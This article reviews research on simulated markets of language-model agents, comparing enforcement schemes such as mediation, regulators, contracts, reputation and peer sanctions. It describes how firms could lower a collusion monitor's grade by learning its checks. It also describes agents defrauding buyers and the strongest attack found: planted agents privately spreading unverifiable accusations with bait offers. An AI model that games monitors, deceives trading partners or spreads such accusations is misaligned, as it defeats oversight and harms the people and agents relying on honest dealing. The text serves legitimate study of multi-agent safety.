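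Suspending one firm could also lead the monitor to wrongly flag the other. The remaining firm would be the only supplier of both products, so the monitor would detect a market dominated by one firm. The rules would have to exclude rounds during a suspension to protect the remaining firm.

The monitor can also miss collusion. If both firms gradually cut their output of each product by 18% from the competitive level, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,582 instead of $1,444. Their market shares and degree of specialization stay the same, so the monitor would assign grade 0, meaning no evidence of collusion.

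The grade behind the main result uses the same two measures as the monitor, so firms could lower their grade by learning what the monitor checks, without competing any harder. Total profit was 16% lower than without rules, but fines account for some of the drop, so it doesn't show that customers paid less.

The researchers acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. They note that the market had only two firms, with no contracts, no private information and no way to enter or leave. A penalized firm therefore couldn't return under a new name. The regulator also had exact figures for everything the firms produced. In the translation deal, a regulator with such figures would know that the seller had delivered 5,000 descriptions but not that most were filler.

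## A simulated marketplace with eight enforcement schemes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared their regulator with a written ban and with no rules, but not with other ways of punishing cheats. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight enforcement schemes in one simulated market. A mediator that guaranteed the exchange did best, and fines imposed by other traders did worst.

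### The market

Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods, with six agents making each good. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes, but it gains nothing from consuming the good it makes, so agents have to barter. When two agents swap one unit each, each has a net gain of 2 points, so the swap creates 4 points in total.

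An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. In a one-for-one swap, a defector keeps a unit that cost 1 point to make and may be able to trade it for one worth 3. It has to trade quickly, because stocks shrink by a fifth every round and are then rounded down, so a single leftover unit disappears.

Each agent starts with 7 to 9 neighbors that it can trade with. It can send private and public messages, and it sees its past dealings with each partner. Its instructions tell it to maximize its own points and say that it has no obligation to cooperate.

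The market ran for 200 rounds, and only the original 18 agents took part in the first 50. Ng and Shen then added simple programs that always defect: four in round 51, four in round 101 and eight in round 151. By the end, 16 of the 34 traders were these programs.

### The rules and the ranking

One market had only the messages and the trading histories, and served as the baseline. Each of the other seven added one scheme.

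- **Mediation:** Before trading starts, agents propose rules for a mediator and vote on them. In each trade, either party can hand its side to the mediator for free. If both do, the mediator applies the chosen rule, such as carrying out the swap as agreed, and neither can defect. If only one does, a separate rule applies, such as canceling the trade.
- **Network rewiring:** Agents can cut links to neighbors and request new ones. They also see a reputation score for every agent.
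- **Regulator:** A program adapted from the one that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues built looks for frequent defection, repeated cheating of one partner, low production and low trading. It gives a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension.
- **Contracts:** Two agents can sign a binding deal. A party that breaks it pays the other 6 points.
- **Reputation:** Agents see everyone's score but can't change their links.
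- **Adjudicator:** A victim pays 1 point to file a complaint, which the adjudicator checks against the public trading record. A guilty agent pays 5 points and the victim receives 3. A false complaint costs the complainant another 2.
- **Peer sanctions:** Any agent can pay 1 point to take 3 from any other. Everyone learns of the sanction, but the target doesn't learn who imposed it.

The table gives the average number of points that each original agent earned.

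| Scheme | Rounds 1–50 (no planted defectors) | 51–100 (4) | 101–150 (8) | 151–200 (16) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Baseline | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
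| Adjudicator | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Peer sanctions | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation beat the baseline by 29%, but four of the seven schemes did worse than having no scheme.

### Losses before any planted defector arrived

Ng and Shen blame the failure of peer sanctions on the second-order free-rider problem. That could explain why sanctions didn't help, but not why agents earned 41% less than in the baseline during the first 50 rounds, when there were no planted defectors to punish. If nobody punished, agents should have earned about as much as in the baseline.

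The gap then hardly changed. It was 129 points in the first 50 rounds, and 135, 137 and 123 in the later periods. This counts against Ng and Shen's other explanation, that the cost of sanctions grows with the number of adversaries.

Too much punishment would explain the loss better than too little. Each point an agent spends on a sanction takes 3 points from the target, so 4 points are lost in total. If sanctions caused the whole loss, the average agent would have spent about 32 points on them in the first 50 rounds, or roughly two points every three rounds. Agents could sanction anyone, including competitors that had not cheated.

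But the loss could also have come from fewer trades, defection among the original agents, or chance. Ng and Shen don't report how many sanctions the agents imposed, whom they punished, or how often the original agents defected in this market, so the cause is unknown.

Their explanation for the adjudicator's poor result has the same weakness. They argue that the filing fee and the risk of a fine deterred complaints, but if agents had merely stopped filing complaints, their earnings would also have stayed near the baseline. Instead, agents earned 35% less than the baseline before the planted defectors arrived. A genuine victim also had little reason to keep quiet, since it would pay 1 point and receive 3. Even a victim unsure of the verdict would gain on average by filing if its chance of winning were above 60%.

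Average earnings in this market rose from 206 to 242 points after the first group of new defectors arrived, and only later fell below their starting level. This contradicts Ng and Shen's claim that each group permanently degraded the market.

### Contracts, scores and suspensions

Agents offered each other 4,817 contracts and rejected or ignored 30% of them. Of the 3,330 that came due, 21% were broken by one of the parties. The 6-point penalty is much more than an agent could gain by withholding a single unit, so some agents may have broken contracts because they didn't have the goods ready. Planted defectors may have committed other breaches. Ng and Shen don't separate the two.

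They attribute the poor result to the extra steps that contracts require, which reduced the number of trades to 2,717, compared with 8,330 under mediation. However, the baseline had 12,563 trades, and agents with contracts earned 93% as much from less than a quarter of that number, probably because their trades were larger. The number of trades is therefore a poor measure of how well a market works.

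The reputation score favored defectors because every agent started with a perfect score of 1 and each defection lowered it by only 10%. A planted defector arrived with a perfect record and still had a score of 0.59 after cheating five times in a row. This is the opposite of making newcomers accept worse terms until they prove themselves. But this flaw can't explain why the reputation market already trailed the baseline in the first 50 rounds.

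The regulator matched the baseline at first and did better in every later period. It also produced the most equal earnings, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same) of 0.068, compared with 0.221 under mediation.

Its rules could still cause one penalty to trigger another. An agent commits an offence if it completes fewer than two trades in five rounds, or if it produces less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row. A suspension stops it from trading and producing for exactly three rounds. If those rounds count towards the limits, the agent has already committed the production offence when it returns, and it has had only two rounds to make the required trades. This is an inference from the published rules, since Ng and Shen don't say whether the program ignores suspended rounds. The regulator's results were steady, with no sign of a runaway cascade of penalties.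 An honest agent that stopped trading to avoid cheats would also break the trading rule.

### Why mediation did so well

Agents sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator, and none defected in the rest. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred defection even in trades made without it. Without a defection rate for the baseline, it's hard to tell whether the original agents would have defected anyway.

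The agents also had instructions to delegate to the mediator when dealing with any partner that had defected before, and the instructions described delegation as their "strongest tool against defection." Ng and Shen don't print the instructions for the other schemes, so those schemes may have come with less advice.

The mediator also charged no fee. Its advantage over the baseline comes to about 1.3 points per mediated trade, or a third of what a one-for-one swap creates. If the original agents had paid a fee of that size and traded just as much, they would have been no better off than in the baseline.

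Surprisingly, earnings under mediation rose from 359 to 407 points as more defectors arrived. The agents may have learned to trade better, or the new defectors may have supplied useful goods when the mediator forced them to deliver. A 200-round run without planted defectors would have helped separate these explanations.

### Accusations that nobody could check

Ng and Shen then replaced the simple defectors with agents running on DeepSeek-V3 and wrote six versions of the agents' instructions to find the most damaging attack on the mediated market.

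| Attack | Points per original agent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple defectors, for comparison | 1,556 | n/a |
| Basic instructions to do harm | 1,773 | +14.0% |
| Generic lies | 1,489 | −4.3% |
| Lies based on real events | 1,452 | −6.7% |
| Targeting the best-connected agents | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Lies to both sides of a trading pair | 1,519 | −2.4% |
| Accusations about motives, plus bait offers | 1,350 | −13.3% |

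In the strongest attack, the attacker privately mentioned a real trade to one agent, then accused the agent's partner in that trade of something no record could disprove. For example, it might say that the partner had delivered as agreed in round 54 but was saving its best offers for someone else. The agent could confirm the trade in the public record but could not check the motive. Ng and Shen think this is why the attack worked better than false claims about events, which agents could look up and dismiss.

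The attackers sent 1,099 such messages and 766 bait offers. Between rounds 51 and 100, the original agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than they did when the market contained simple defectors instead. A mediator can't prevent this damage, because it protects a trade only after two agents have agreed to make one. The accused agent loses business without any formal penalty, and because the messages are private, it may never learn what it was accused of.

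The strongest attack combined accusations with bait offers, so their separate effects are unknown. Chance may also explain much of the results, since Ng and Shen ran each attack only once. The first attack raised earnings by 217 points, a larger change than the 206-point drop from the strongest attack. Ng and Shen suggest that the clumsy attackers gave the other agents more partners to trade with, but two runs under identical conditions might also differ by that much.

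They also ran each of the eight schemes only once. Mediation's lead of 204 points over network rewiring is no larger than the swings between attacks, so their order might reverse in another run. The 524-point gap between the baseline and peer sanctions is harder to attribute to chance. All the agents used the same model, so the ranking could differ with another model.

Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken mediation but not defeat it. They define robustness relative to the baseline under the same attack, but they don't report that comparison. The attackers were instructed to vote for weaker rules, but they seem to have had no chance to change the mediator, because the agents had voted in round 1, 50 rounds before the first attackers arrived. In an open marketplace, a cheat could be present from the start and use Sybil identities to outvote everyone else.

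### Contracts and reputation in other experiments

Contracts did better than mediation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six versions of language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. On the scale in the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

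| Scheme | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's past games | 0.32 | n/a |
| Reputation, also showing earlier partners' games | 0.23 | n/a |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A contract in these games is a promise of payments that depend on what each player does. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the players agree that a lone defector must pay 2 to the other player. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

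This is an automatic fine that is always applied to the right player, so in the deterrence condition p is 1 and q is 0, and it should work well. Mediation came second mainly because two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to use the mediator. In Ng and Shen's market, agents with contracts also had to produce and deliver goods on time, so a contract could fail even when no agent meant to cheat.

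Reputation did badly in both studies. In *CoopEval*, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with strangers with no record. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result for RepuNet, the system that inspired Ng and Shen's network rewiring. After each encounter, a RepuNet agent writes a short opinion of its partner, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep the connection. It can also gossip about the partner to other agents.

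The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs with 20 GPT-4o mini agents.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose by a similar amount with two other models. In that game, half the agents were told to be altruistic, so cooperators could find and keep one another. Agents in *CoopEval* were told to maximize their own points, and those in the reputation tests met random partners they couldn't refuse. In Ng and Shen's market, even baseline agents could remember which agents had cheated and refuse their offers, so a reputation system could add less.

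Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, so their results don't show how RepuNet would perform if agents spread accusations to harm their rivals.

### Goods, services and the limits of prevention

Ng and Shen conclude that a market should favor "prevention over punishment". Their ranking only partly supports this. Mediation came first, but network rewiring and the regulator, which came second and third, exclude or fine agents after they misbehave. The best scheme in *CoopEval* was also, in effect, a fine.

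Penalties can also work well when buyers can check what they received. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents sold goods of hidden quality. A seller could guarantee a product with a deposit, and a buyer could pay $1 to challenge a guaranteed product. If the product was worse than advertised, the buyer received the deposit.

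| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' total benefit | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

A seller earned $4 from a genuine high-quality product and $6 from a fake one, but lost an $8 deposit if a buyer successfully challenged the fake. Selling fakes was therefore less profitable than selling genuine products if buyers challenged more than a quarter of the fakes. A challenge always revealed the true quality, so honest sellers never lost their deposits. Deposits did not help in every condition. When the sellers received messages about a price war, counterfeit sales were about the same with deposits (8.0) as without (9.8).

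Mediation needs someone who can make both parties deliver. Ng and Shen's program could do this because it controlled every unit in the market. Real platforms often have less information. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a secondhand market that recorded a sale as complete once both parties had confirmed it. Under ordinary instructions, 15% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed to were recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. The figure was 33% when the sellers were told to exploit other traders. A mediator relying on such records would release payment for these deals.

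Enforcement is harder still for services, because even the customer may be unable to judge the work. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play customers and experts, where only the expert knew whether a problem needed a cheap or an expensive treatment. One-time markets mostly collapsed unless the experts were instructed to care about everyone's earnings or a liability rule forced them to solve the problem. Over 16 rounds, low prices brought customers back, but experts without instructions to care about others kept trying to defraud them. Letting customers recognize an expert they had used before made little consistent difference. The liability rule restored trade by guaranteeing the result, but in a real market somebody would have to determine whether the expert had solved the problem.

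In the translation deal, a mediator would exchange the file for the $60 even if most of the file were filler. For work whose quality is a matter of judgment, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes adding a stake from the seller and a challenge procedure much like UMA's, with a panel to settle disputes. The panel could confiscate the stake, so a marketplace for services that starts with prevention may still need penalties and a way to protect honest sellers from mistaken verdicts.
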